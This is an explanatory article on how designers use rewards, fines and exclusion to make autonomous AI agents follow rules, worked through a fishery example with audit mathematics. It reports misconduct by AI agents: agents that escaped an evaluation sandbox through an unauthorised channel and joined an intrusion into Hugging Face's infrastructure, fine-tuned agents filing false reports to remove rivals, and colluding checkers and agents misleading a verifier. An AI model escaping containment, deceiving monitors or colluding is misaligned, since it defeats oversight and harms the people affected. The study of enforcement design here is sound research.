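# Reward, penalty and exclusion mechanisms for ethical compliance by autonomous agents

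## The compliance problem and the three instruments

Reward, penalty and exclusion mechanisms give an autonomous agent a reason to follow a rule it would otherwise profit from breaking. An autonomous agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing many actions itself, usually without a person approving each one. It may place trades, answer customers or bid for a share of a limited supply. The designer sets the rule and attaches consequences to it, and can be a platform, a regulator, a developer or a group of agents acting together. The deployer is the person or firm an agent acts for. Compliance means following the stated rule, whatever the motive.

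Economists developed most of the theory for people and firms. Software agents differ from both because a deployer can copy them, replace them overnight or rewrite their goals. But the underlying problem is much older than software, and a shared fishery is a good example.

### Why agents break a rule that benefits them all

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, simulated a fishery for agents that run on language models. A lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Five agents each decide how much to catch in a month, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to the limit of 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. The obvious rule is that nobody takes more than 10 tons a month.

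Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons. The remaining 40 tons grow to only 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the group must again leave 50, so it can catch only 30 in the second month, or 6 tons each. Over the two months, the rule-breaker catches 26 tons instead of 20, each of the others catches 16 instead of 20, and the group's total catch falls by 10 tons.

Universal restraint is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Universal greed fits that definition better. If the other four fishers take 20 tons each, one who takes only 10 leaves 10 tons to double. After an equal split of the next catch, that fisher has 14 tons in total, but would have had 20 by taking as much as the others. So all five take 20 and empty the lake. From the third month on, they are all worse off than under the rule.

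Scholars disagree about what is at fault here. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to common property, arguing that a resource open to everyone yields no rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of using it. Hardin's much better-known essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), blamed free choice in a world of limited capacity and called for coercion. Karpoff (2021) considers Hardin's account conceptually flawed and prefers the line of work that includes Gordon. The disagreement affects the choice of instrument, because Hardin's diagnosis points towards commands and punishments, while Gordon's points towards the question of who may fish.

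A collapse does not always require self-interest, either. In the simulation, four of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full twelve months in 53% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch. These scores are from 2024 models and are out of date, but the distinction between self-interest and lack of foresight still matters, because an incentive works on an agent that compares payoffs, and an agent that does not look ahead will miss a consequence that arrives next month.

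### What a mechanism has to achieve

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would lead self-interested agents to produce it. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each agent does best by behaving as the designer intends. It must usually also satisfy a participation constraint, meaning that each agent must do at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it. If the designer enforces a fishing quota so harshly that every fisher moves to another lake, the quota may protect the original lake, but it no longer governs anyone's conduct.

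*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) splits incentive compatibility for AI agents into honesty and obedience. The agent must do best by truthfully reporting what it is and what it can do, and then following the instruction it receives. The mechanism must also deter the agent from combining a false report with disobedience. For example, a fisher might gain by understating the size of their boat to attract lighter inspection and then using its full capacity to overfish, even if neither deviation would benefit them alone.

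In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) write the basic operation as a subtraction, in which an agent's new payoff is its old payoff minus a sanction that applies only when it deviates from the rule. If the sanction is large enough, following the rule becomes a Nash equilibrium. They add that somebody has to monitor conduct, decide whether a violation took place, and impose the sanction. Their algebra assumes that every deviation is sanctioned, but real monitoring misses some violations and sometimes accuses agents that complied.

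### Incentives and regimentation

A designer who can make the violation impossible needs no incentive. Researchers who study multi-agent systems call this regimentation. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of traffic, where closing a road regiments drivers, whereas a fine leaves them free to break the rule and pay. On the lake, regimentation would be a winch that stops at 10 tons. It is often easy in software, since a platform can reject the eleventh ton or withhold the password that the forbidden action requires.

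Bergemann and colleagues model a permission as the extreme case of a reward schedule, in which forbidden actions have a payoff of minus infinity. This obscures a practical difference, because a fine depends on somebody noticing the violation afterwards, while a block has to stop every violation before it happens.

Regimentation can also be difficult to build. *Governing Governance* (2017) raises this problem and adds that regimentation leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between intercepting an agent's messages, which takes away its autonomy, and controlling its internal states, which is hard to do when agents are built differently.

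Blocks can also fail. In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in cybersecurity evaluations that were meant to keep them isolated. As Törnberg recounts in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), the agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A block is probably better than an incentive where it is feasible and the rule has no exceptions. Incentives are for the remaining cases and for when a block fails.

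### Reward, penalty, exclusion

A reward is a benefit that an agent receives for following the rule or, in practice, for going a period without being flagged. A penalty takes something from an agent after a flagged violation, such as money, a deposit or part of its score. Exclusion withdraws access to a benefit after a flagged violation, temporarily or permanently. Nardin and colleagues imagine an energy market in which the regulator can penalize a provider by fining it between 1 and 5% of its monthly profit, or exclude a broker by barring it from signing new contracts for up to 30 days.

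Exclusion is a kind of penalty, but it deserves separate treatment because it can also remove the opportunity to offend. Nardin and colleagues call this incapacitation and distinguish it from deterrence, which works through fear of a sanction. A fisher who loses a licence loses income and, if the ban is enforced, the chance to overfish the lake. This kind of exclusion is regimentation that starts after a violation. In the scheme of Pierucci and colleagues, for example, an offender moves from an "active" to a "suspended" state in which fewer actions are open to it.

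The instruments also draw on different resources. Rewards need funds, and the designer must keep paying them to every compliant agent, including those that would have complied without them. Bergemann and colleagues note, however, that raising a reward need not cost money if it is a number in a training procedure. This helps a developer, but a platform that deals with other people's agents still has to offer something the agents or their deployers value.

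Penalties require something the designer can take. Software that owns no property has nothing to forfeit, and its deployer may be a company with almost no money. Economists call this limit on what an agent can be made to pay "limited liability". Exclusion does not require collecting anything, but the designer must control access to a benefit that is hard to find elsewhere. For example, a fisher who loses a licence for one lake loses little if they can move to an equally good one.

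### Conduct and motive

According to Sun and colleagues, people follow burdensome rules either because they fear punishment or because they have a civic conscience. An agent trained only to maximise its own reward has no such conscience unless somebody builds one in. Human institutions depend on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation, and AI systems may have no reliable counterpart to these. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want compliance to be "incentive-compatible rather than disposition-dependent". A companion paper on price collusion, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), treats agents as black boxes that designers can count on to respond to payoffs, constraints and access rights, but should not count on to follow norms from within.

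The fishery experiments partly support this. When Piatti and colleagues prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, the resource lasted significantly longer, although the payoffs had not changed. Something resembling moral reasoning can therefore change agents' behaviour without any incentive, but it is fragile. When the experimenters placed a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit among four established GPT-4o agents, the resource survived in 33% of runs, down from 53%. In some runs the four persuaded the newcomer to cooperate, and incentives are meant for the runs in which persuasion fails.

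Their own weakness is that they affect only what the designer measures. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar who analyses AI agents through the economics of delegation, warns that capable agents are likely to achieve measurable goals at the expense of goals that are hard to measure. Under a quota on landed fish, for example, an agent that throws small fish back dead and lands ten tons of large ones has kept the rule but damaged the stock. Törnberg expects a similar problem in scientific publishing, where credits for peer review may produce superficial reviews.

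An agent cannot learn from an incentive whether a rule is good or when an emergency justifies breaking it. An incentive also works only as long as the payoffs behind it last. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) observes that incentive structures erode as participants adapt, so institutions must either update or stop functioning. An agent that complies only for the payoff has no reason to continue once enforcement ends, whereas one that has internalised the norm would keep complying without outside support.

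### Who bears the incentive

A fine changes conduct only if it influences whoever or whatever makes the decisions, which may be the software itself. A developer can include the penalty in training, so that the agent's behaviour adjusts before deployment. Or the deployer's instructions may set a goal such as profit, and a capable agent can infer that fines hinder that goal. If neither holds, the agent will behave the same way however often the platform takes money from an account.

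None of this requires a view on whether software really wants anything. Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of "AI preferences". The term may refer literally to the rewards used in training, although what training instils is opaque. Or it may be shorthand for a pattern of coherent choices, as when economists infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. The second reading is enough for a designer, provided the choices are stable.

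The deployer is easier to sanction because it has a bank account and can change the agent or switch it off. Törnberg argues that accountability must rest on identifiable human or organisational operators because agents are so easy to copy and replace. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a new instance can appear under a new ID after an agent's ID is punished, and that punishing the underlying model also affects every other instance, including those that did nothing wrong.

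The company that supplies the deployer's model makes training decisions that affect every agent built on it, but may know little about any particular deployment. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the preprint of Kolt's article, sketches a liability rule that would cover those who design, deploy and supervise agents.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) accepts that the law must tie each AI action to a human, but argues that this is not enough, because agents make countless decisions that no person reviews and a competent agent may cause harm without telling anyone. It proposes that the AI face consequences directly, through an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, with its own money and computing power. AIs need those resources for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should deter violations. The disagreement with Törnberg depends on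 how much control deployers have. Holding the deployer liable is enough if it can correct its agent, but otherwise the fine punishes someone who could not have prevented the violation. The proposal also relies on a prediction that AIs will share control only with other AIs whose goals match their own.

### The running case

We can compare the instruments using a single set of numbers for a hypothetical fishery that is larger and managed, where software agents direct the boats. We assume that each agent chooses whatever earns its deployer the most, so a consequence for one is a consequence for both. The payoffs are in units of value, not tons of fish.

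| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | gain from violation: what an agent earns in one period by breaking the rule, compared with keeping it | 10 |
| v | value of access to the fishery, per period, to a member | 12 |
| u | outside option: what an agent earns per period without access | 4 |
| δ | discount factor: the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's | 0.9 |
| p | detection rate: probability of a flag in a period of violation | 0.25 |
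| q | false-flag rate: probability of a flag in a period of compliance | 0.02 |

The last two values come from random audits. In each period the designer audits an agent with probability 0.25. An audit always detects a violator, so p is 0.25. It wrongly flags a compliant agent 8% of the time, so q is 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02. Rewards and fines are applied in the same period as the conduct, and exclusion starts in the next period.

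All three instruments make compliance more attractive relative to violation. Without them, compliance pays 12 in a period and violation pays 22. If detection were perfect, a reward of 3 for compliance would change the comparison to 15 against 22, and a fine of 3 for violation would change it to 12 against 19. Either way, the advantage of violation would shrink from 10 to 7. Exclusion would not change payoffs in the present period, but would lower the violator's later earnings from 12 to 4 per period for as long as it is excluded. After discounting, the first loss of 8 counts as 7.2 in today's decision.

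Imperfect audits weaken all three instruments. Most violators would collect the reward, escape the fine and keep their access, while a few compliant agents would be sanctioned by mistake. How large a reward or fine must be, and how long an exclusion must last, therefore depend on both p and q. Wrongful sanctions also make membership less worthwhile. A compliant member earns 12 per period inside the fishery and 4 outside it, so it would be better off leaving if wrongful sanctions reduced its earnings by more than 8 per period.

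## Detecting violations and handling false reports

### Why false flags weaken every instrument

An agent that risks punishment even when it keeps the rule has less reason to keep it. Let S be an agent's loss from being flagged, whether a fine, a missed reward or the value of lost access. If a violator is flagged with probability p in a period and a compliant agent with probability q, their expected losses are p × S and q × S. Breaking the rule therefore raises an agent's expected loss by (p − q) × S. An agent that compares payoffs complies when this increase is at least as large as g, the gain from violation.

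In the fishery, violators are flagged with probability p = 0.25 and compliant agents with probability q = 0.02. The difference is 0.23, so the penalty for a flag must be about 43.5 units to cancel a gain of 10. Without false flags, a penalty of 40 would be enough. If q rose to 0.15, the penalty would have to be 100. If q reached 0.25, no penalty would deter violations, because violators and compliant agents would expect to lose the same amount.

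A designer who considers only the detection rate can make enforcement worse. Suppose the designer replaces the audits with a cheap sensor that flags 30% of violators and 10% of compliant agents. The sensor catches more violators than the audits did, but p − q drops to 0.20, so the penalty for a flag must rise to 50.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, reach the same result for courts, which can acquit the guilty or convict the innocent. Both errors weaken deterrence equally, because the detection rate is in effect multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. In the fishery, no violator passes an audit and 8% of compliant agents fail one, so the audit rate of 0.25 falls to an effective rate of 0.25 × (1 − 0 − 0.08) = 0.23.

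The fishery's false flags weaken deterrence only slightly. Eliminating them would raise p − q to 0.25, but so would auditing 27% of agents instead of 25%. They matter more to the agents wrongly flagged. If 95 of 100 agents comply, the audits flag an average of 1.9 compliant agents and 1.25 violators per period, so three in five flagged agents have done nothing wrong. That share grows as compliance improves. Polinsky and Shavell add that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities, so false flags also make the participation constraint harder to satisfy.

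Language models can do the auditing, and *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives a rough idea of their error rates. The study used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge agents in three simulated settings, and compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive judge. The error rates assume that the more expensive judge is right.

| Setting | Violators flagged | Compliant agents flagged | Difference (percentage points) |
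|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | 75.7% | 3.1% | 72.6 |
| Chatbot competition | 79.9% | 17.7% | 62.2 |
| Fishery | 75.8% | 5.5% | 70.3 |

In the chatbot setting, the cheap judge had the highest detection rate but the smallest difference between its detection and false-report rates, and that difference is what deters violations. The figures cover an agent's whole run, not a single period, so they can't replace p and q in the running case. They probably also overstate the cheap judge's performance, since it could read the agents' written reasoning, which a platform usually cannot see.

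### Audits, reports and who pays for them

The designer can run a central audit, in which it decides whom to inspect and pays for every inspection, or it can let agents report each other. Polinsky and Shavell argue that whether a society can leave enforcement to private parties depends on who has the information. Victims of a broken contract know who broke it, so the law lets them sue. Public investigators have to find offenders who are hard to identify, as with most crimes and many environmental violations.

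Agents that share an environment often already have the information needed to detect violations. A neighbouring boat may see an oversized catch that the fishery's office could find only by sending an inspector, and marketing agents read each other's posts to learn what works. Reports can therefore raise p with little extra monitoring, but they can also raise q. An auditor who gains nothing from a flag makes mistakes at a rate the designer can measure and reduce, whereas a competitor may want a compliant rival to be flagged.

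Monitoring also takes work. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) reviews ways to get it done. The platform can monitor agents itself or pay some of them to do it. It can fund monitoring from fines, but this fails if violators leave without paying and return under a new identity. If monitors are unpaid, each agent would rather leave the work to others. This problem is called second-order free riding, where an agent follows the rule but leaves others to enforce it. The paper proposes charging agents to use the platform and paying monitors out of the charge, in tokens that have no other use.

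### Paying monitors in tokens

Their example is a website where software agents post content, under rules against such things as copyrighted images and abuse. A post is worth 1 to the agent that submits it. Checking a post costs the checker a smaller amount. At first, Alechina and colleagues assume that agents break the rules only by accident, in a fixed share of submissions. With a share of one in five, each round has four steps:

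1. The system picks an agent at random to submit a post. The agent pays one token to another randomly chosen agent whose holdings are below a cap.
2. The system asks for a checker. Every agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the post keeps the rules, it appears on the site and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the post breaks the rules, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent with at least five tokens pays five of them to the checker.

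One check in five finds a violation, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. Checkers earn nothing for approving posts without reading them. They also earn nothing for inventing violations, because a claim counts only with evidence that others can verify with almost no effort.

A randomly chosen agent, rather than the offender, pays the checker. Because accidents are equally likely for every agent, each pays the same on average as it would if the system charged offenders. The payment also keeps the number of tokens in circulation constant. If the platform itself collected and paid the tokens, a run of lucky or unlucky checks would put too many tokens into circulation or take too many out.

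Alechina and colleagues prove that this works if there are enough agents and they are patient, with a discount factor close to 1. Some threshold k then exists at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its own strategy. An agent with few tokens volunteers because it might otherwise be unable to pay for its next post, while an agent with many declines because it would wait a long time before spending another one. Someone checks every post, and no violation appears on the site.

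There is also a bad equilibrium in which nobody volunteers to monitor, every post appears unchecked, and no single agent gains by starting to check. Agents volunteer earlier when more of the others do, because each is then rarely picked and wants a larger reserve of tokens. When few others volunteer, an agent can safely wait until its last token. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the platform announce the equilibrium with monitoring and ask agents to play it.

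The supply of tokens also matters. If there are too few, agents often cannot pay for a post, and if there are too many, nearly all agents feel they have enough and nobody volunteers. The agents' total benefit rises with the average number of tokens per agent until that average reaches the threshold k, where the benefit falls to zero because nobody volunteers. The best average is therefore just below k, but a designer who is unsure of the threshold should probably stay well below it.

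#### When agents break the rule on purpose

Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents choose whether to violate the rules. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would attempt one. Monitors are rewarded only for finding violations, so they would then stop looking, and agents would again gain from violating the rules.

The solution is to check only some submissions and accept a small rate of attempted violations. The right share to check makes an agent indifferent between keeping and breaking the rule. In the fishery, a violator earns 22 and a compliant agent 12. If an inspector who finds a violation confiscates the whole catch, the necessary share is 1 − 12/22, or about 45% of catches. At the fishery's audit rate of 25%, a violator would keep the catch three times out of four and earn 16.5 on average, which is still more than 12. Alechina and colleagues assume that monitors never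 accuse a compliant agent. If inspectors instead wrongly flag 8% of the compliant agents they check, the fishery's error rate, and confiscate their catches, the necessary share rises to about 48%.

The designer also picks a tolerable rate of attempted violations, say 5%, and pays 20 tokens for each one found, so that a check again earns one token on average. The platform then adjusts the checking rate to the violation rate it observes. If 10% of catches break the rule, it checks about 73% of them, and a violation earns an agent only 6 on average, so agents violate less. If only 4% do, it checks about 32%, and a violation earns 15. Alechina and colleagues admit that this is perverse, since the platform now needs some violations so that its monitors get paid. At 5%, an agent also does exactly as well by cheating as by complying, so the system limits violations without giving any individual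 agent a positive reason to stop.

Colluding agents might approve each other's violations. If checkers are drawn at random from a population of 1,000, a submission from a member of a 50-agent coalition has roughly a 5% chance of being checked by another member. If three checkers must all approve, the chance that all three belong to the coalition is about 1 in 9,000, but the platform then uses three checks for every submission.

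In simulations with 1,000 agents, token holdings settled within about five rounds per agent, even from an extreme start, and then remained stable. With 100 agents, they fluctuated about ten times as much. The simulated agents were programmed to follow the threshold rule, so the simulations tested how tokens circulate but not whether agents would choose to monitor.

The design depends on evidence that is easy to obtain and impossible to dispute. Agents can weigh a catch to determine whether it is too large, but they can honestly disagree about whether an advertisement is deceptive, and a dishonest agent can exploit that doubt.

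### When reports become weapons

Ye and Steinhardt studied that kind of dispute with language-model agents in three settings. In the first, agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbot services answered the same request, and simulated users picked the better answer. The third was a fishery adapted from one by Piatti and colleagues. The agents received rules based on Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and any agent could report any other. The only sanction was removal by the platform, which reduced all of an agent's later rewards to zero.

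Half the agents in each run were badly behaved. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some of these on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They prompted the others to win at any cost, and some versions of the prompt included a hint or an explicit instruction to use reports against competitors.

The simplest mechanism, Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports. In the marketing and chatbot settings, it removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones that had been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned agents filed false reports although nobody had trained or told them to. One wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition" before reporting an agent with a similar product.

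In the fishery, by contrast, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt plausibly suggest that this is because an advertiser gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, while a fisher gains most from the removal of those who take too much. Agents prompted to win by any means ignored this difference, and their false reports removed most agents from the fishery within three rounds.

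Naive fails because it lets competitors determine q through their reports. If they report everyone equally often, p equals q and removal deters nobody, however severe it is. Suppose that 60% of violators and 60% of compliant agents are reported in each period, so that p − q is zero under Naive. If every report instead triggered an audit like those in the running case, p would be 0.60, q would be 0.60 × 0.08 = 0.048, and p − q would be about 0.55. But the designer would have to audit 60% of the agents each period instead of 25%, without losing accuracy.

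### Five ways to treat a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared Naive with four alternatives. In Checked, a very small language model reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. But the platform has to run a check for every report, and an agent whose report fails can file another.

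Under Backfire, the platform removes any agent whose report the check rejects. This stops agents from flooding the platform with false reports, but it punishes one honest mistake as severely as repeated lying.

RepVote gives every reporter a reliability score, which starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused, and the platform runs a check once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, while a discredited agent needs others to back it up. After the check, the scores of everyone who reported the accused go up or down, but a false report never gets its author removed.

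RepVote's weakness is that an agent can buy credibility with true reports and spend it on false ones. EscRepVote makes each further false report more expensive than the last. For an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports, its formula is:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Under EscRepVote, an agent with six confirmed reports and three rejected ones has a reliability of 8 / 27, or about 0.30, because the rejected reports count as 3 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 18. RepVote would count them as 3 and give the agent 8 / 12, the same score as a newcomer. Three agents with the EscRepVote score would have to report the same target to trigger a check. To return to 2/3 under EscRepVote, the agent would need 36 confirmed reports in total, or 60 after a fourth false report. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its score at 2/3 or above with up to 100 false ones under RepVote, but only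 9 under EscRepVote.

Escalation also penalizes honest agents for their mistakes, because the formula treats mistakes and lies the same way. An agent that is wrong in 5% of its reports has a reliability of 0.54 after 200 reports, and the score keeps falling. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to show much of this effect. A platform that operates for years would probably have to stop counting old mistakes.

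Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents it had removed as a run went on. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The three settings and four types of badly behaved agent make 12 combinations.

| Mechanism | What a report does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
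| Naive | removes the accused | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | triggers a check of the accused | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | triggers a check that removes either the accused or the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | adds the reporter's reliability to a total that can trigger a check | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | as RepVote, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never came close to chance. Backfire came first in five combinations and EscRepVote in four, but all five of Backfire's wins involved agents that had a hint or an instruction to abuse reports. Such agents file so many false reports that they soon get themselves removed. With fine-tuned agents in the chatbot setting, Backfire fell to 0.72, worse than random removal, because mistaken reports and wrong verdicts led to the removal of too many well-behaved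 agents. A designer who expects open abuse might reasonably choose Backfire, but EscRepVote is preferable when it is unclear what to expect.

Small differences between scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote for fine-tuned marketing agents with four runs per configuration instead of eight, its score rose from 2.76 to 3.40. EscRepVote needed less checking than Checked in eight combinations, but up to 71% more in the others.

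The scores measure how well each mechanism sorted agents, not whether the threat of removal made agents behave better. The sorting was also crude, since an agent with one clear violation in 15 rounds counted the same as one that cheated in every round. Real populations contain many agents in between, and few platforms would expect half their members to misbehave.

The verifier is another weak point. Ye and Steinhardt chose a very small model because a larger one would be too expensive to run on every report. The verifier reads the reporter's reason, so an agent could try to write one that misleads it. The experiment did not include such attacks. In RepVote and EscRepVote, a wrong verdict also lowers an honest reporter's score, so the error affects later cases.

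Removal makes each mistake permanent. In the running case, where the false-flag rate is 0.02 per period, a compliant agent has a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in 15 periods. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspensions or limits on activity as milder sanctions for doubtful cases, though these would also deter less.

Even a perfect verifier can judge only the agents that somebody reports, and reporting in these experiments was voluntary and rare. Ye and Steinhardt propose either requiring agents to review randomly chosen peers, which would be a form of random audit, or paying them a small bonus for each confirmed report, which would work much like the token payment. Either could raise p, but a bonus also gives agents a reason to look for false reports that the verifier will confirm.

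## Rewarding compliance

### The smallest sufficient reward

In the fishery, expected rewards per period must be at least 10 units higher for compliance than for violation to offset the gain from violation. The designer's cost depends on which agents it pays.

Suppose the designer pays a reward R only to agents that pass an audit. It audits a quarter of the agents, and 92% of the compliant agents it audits pass, so a compliant agent receives the reward with probability 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.23. A violator never passes. The reward is therefore large enough when 0.23 × R is at least 10, so R must be at least about 43.5.

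The designer can instead pay every agent it has not flagged. A compliant agent then collects with probability 0.98 and a violator with probability 0.75, because three violators in four escape the audit. The difference is again 0.23, so R is the same, but the designer pays more than four times as much.

| Per agent and period | Pay after a clean audit | Pay unless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant agent's chance of a reward | 0.23 | 0.98 |
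| Violator's chance of a reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Smallest sufficient reward | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Expected outlay on a compliant agent | 10 | 42.6 |
| Expected outlay on a violator | 0 | 32.6 |
| Compliant agent's total earnings | 22 | 54.6 |

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, a survey of the economics of rewards and penalties, call a pay-unless-flagged reward an "annullable carrot". They regard the money paid to uninspected agents as wasted, since violators receive it too. More audits reduce the waste. If the designer audited half the agents, the reward would fall to 21.7 and the outlay under pay-unless-flagged to 20.9. If it audited everyone, both rules would cost 10. Paying after a clean audit costs 10 at any audit rate, because halving the audit rate doubles the reward but halves how often it is paid.

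The wasteful rule, pay-unless-flagged, has an advantage when agents distrust the designer. A designer that pays only after clean audits can save money by quietly auditing less than it promised, and agents that expect this have no reason to comply. Under pay-unless-flagged, the designer saves 43.5 each time it flags a violation, so it has a reason to keep auditing. It also has a reason to invent violations, but Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest think a court may be able to spot a false accusation more easily than a skipped audit.

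Pay-unless-flagged also suits cases where the evidence can prove guilt but not innocence. An investigator may catch an official taking a bribe but cannot show that the official never takes any. An employer who pays above the market wage uses the same rule, since workers keep the extra pay until somebody catches them shirking.

### What the calculation assumes

The designer must be able to pay even when unusually many rewards come due, because agents that doubt its ability to pay will give the promised reward less weight. With 100 compliant agents, it expects to pay 1,000 per period under the clean-audit rule. But if it decides separately whether to audit each agent, it might audit all 100 and owe up to 4,348. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest suggest randomly selecting a fixed number of agents to audit instead. With exactly 25 audits, the designer never owes more than 1,087, and each agent still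 faces a 25% chance of an audit.

The audits must also be able to verify compliance. If 10% of audited violators passed, the smallest sufficient reward would rise to 48.8. Violators would then collect an average of 1.2 per period, so the designer would have to pay compliant agents an average of 11.2 to keep them 10 ahead.

Finally, an agent must not be able to collect the reward while breaking the rule. Suppose a deployer runs one registered boat that keeps its quota and one unregistered boat that overfishes. The reward depends only on the registered boat, so it gives the deployer no reason to recall the other. This matters more as it becomes cheaper to run another copy of an agent.

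### Why agents accept rewards

Rewards easily satisfy the participation constraint. *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) points out that only a reward has compensation built in. An agent that finds the rule too burdensome can ignore the offer and be no worse off. In the fishery, the clean-audit rule raises a compliant member's earnings from 12 to 22, compared with 4 outside. A falsely flagged member loses a payment that it would not have had without the scheme.

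Rewards also don't require the designer to have power over agents that choose not to take part. A charity with no authority over a lake could not fine boats or revoke their licences, but it could pay them to limit their catch, provided it could inspect what they landed. However, boats that turned down the money would carry on overfishing, and the charity could not stop them.

*Carrots versus sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2009) adds that penalties are more dangerous than rewards when the designer has bad intentions, because the designer can use them to enforce a rule that does more harm than good. With rewards, the designer has to offer enough for agents to choose to comply, and the paper argues that the result is always Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. This safeguard is weaker if the designer spends other people's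 money. *The Tragedy of the Carrots* (Galle, 2012) notes that public rewards transfer wealth from taxpayers to the recipients, and taxpayers, unlike agents, cannot decline the bargain.

### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Suppose that 60 of the 100 fishing agents would keep the rule without any reward, perhaps because their developers trained them to. The designer cannot tell which ones, so it pays all 100. Of the 1,000 units it spends per period, 600 go to agents that would have complied anyway, so it spends 25 units, instead of 10, for each of the 40 agents whose conduct changes.

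If the designer knew what each agent gained from violation, it could tailor the rewards and pay the willing agents nothing. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest observe that this would remove the overpayment, but the designer usually lacks the information, and a willing agent has an incentive to appear reluctant. Unnecessary payments transfer money without destroying it, but they still matter to a designer with a limited budget.

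### Newcomers and manufactured problems

Rewards also change who joins. Without them, membership of the fishery is worth 12 per period, so a boat that can earn 15 elsewhere stays away. Under the clean-audit rule, membership is worth 22 and the boat joins. Enough newcomers would exhaust the stock even if each kept to its quota. The pay-unless-flagged rule attracts even more boats, including ones that intend to cheat, since a violator also earns 54.6.

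Wittman (1984), in *Liability for Harm or Restitution for Benefit?*, proposed rewarding activities that benefit others and penalizing those that harm them, a rule of thumb that Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest restate. Newcomers are welcome when their activity benefits others, but not when they draw on a limited stock. An entry fee could also discourage them from joining. A fee of 10 per period would cancel the average clean-audit reward and bring the value of membership back to 12, so the boat with 15 elsewhere would stay there. But agents must be able to afford the fee, and the designer might take it and then withhold the rewards.

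A more serious worry is that agents will cause harm to be paid to stop. If the designer offered rewards only to boats with a record of overfishing, other boats would have a reason to overfish until they qualified. Galle thinks earlier writers dismissed rewards too quickly on this ground, but he still concludes that penalties are often better at discouraging harmful conduct. The designer can remove this incentive by paying every compliant boat the same, whatever its history, as in the running case. However, the designer then also pays boats that never overfished, a waste that the selective offer was meant to avoid.

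Some environmental scholars defend rewards as a fallback when political opposition would block any other regulation. Galle rejects this because it encourages polluters to do more harm or withhold benefits. Driesen and Popp (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*, accept that subsidies cost governments money and are generally less efficient than a broad carbon price, but think American climate subsidies might bring about a transformation that carbon pricing and traditional regulation now seem unlikely to achieve. Galle's objection is strongest where the designer could have used a penalty. A designer who cannot penalise has to compare the reward with doing nothing.

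### Why the bill grows with compliance

The more agents comply, the more rewards the designer has to pay. With 1,000 compliant agents instead of 100, the clean-audit rule costs 10,000 per period. A threat that works costs much less, because the designer never carries it out and can use it again on the next agent. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest named this reuse the multiplication effect in *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect* (2010). At the extreme, the means to punish one agent can deter a whole population, if the agents know the order in which the designer will check them and cannot agree to break the rule together. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest warn in their 2017 survey that the multiplication effect also makes penalties easier to abuse.

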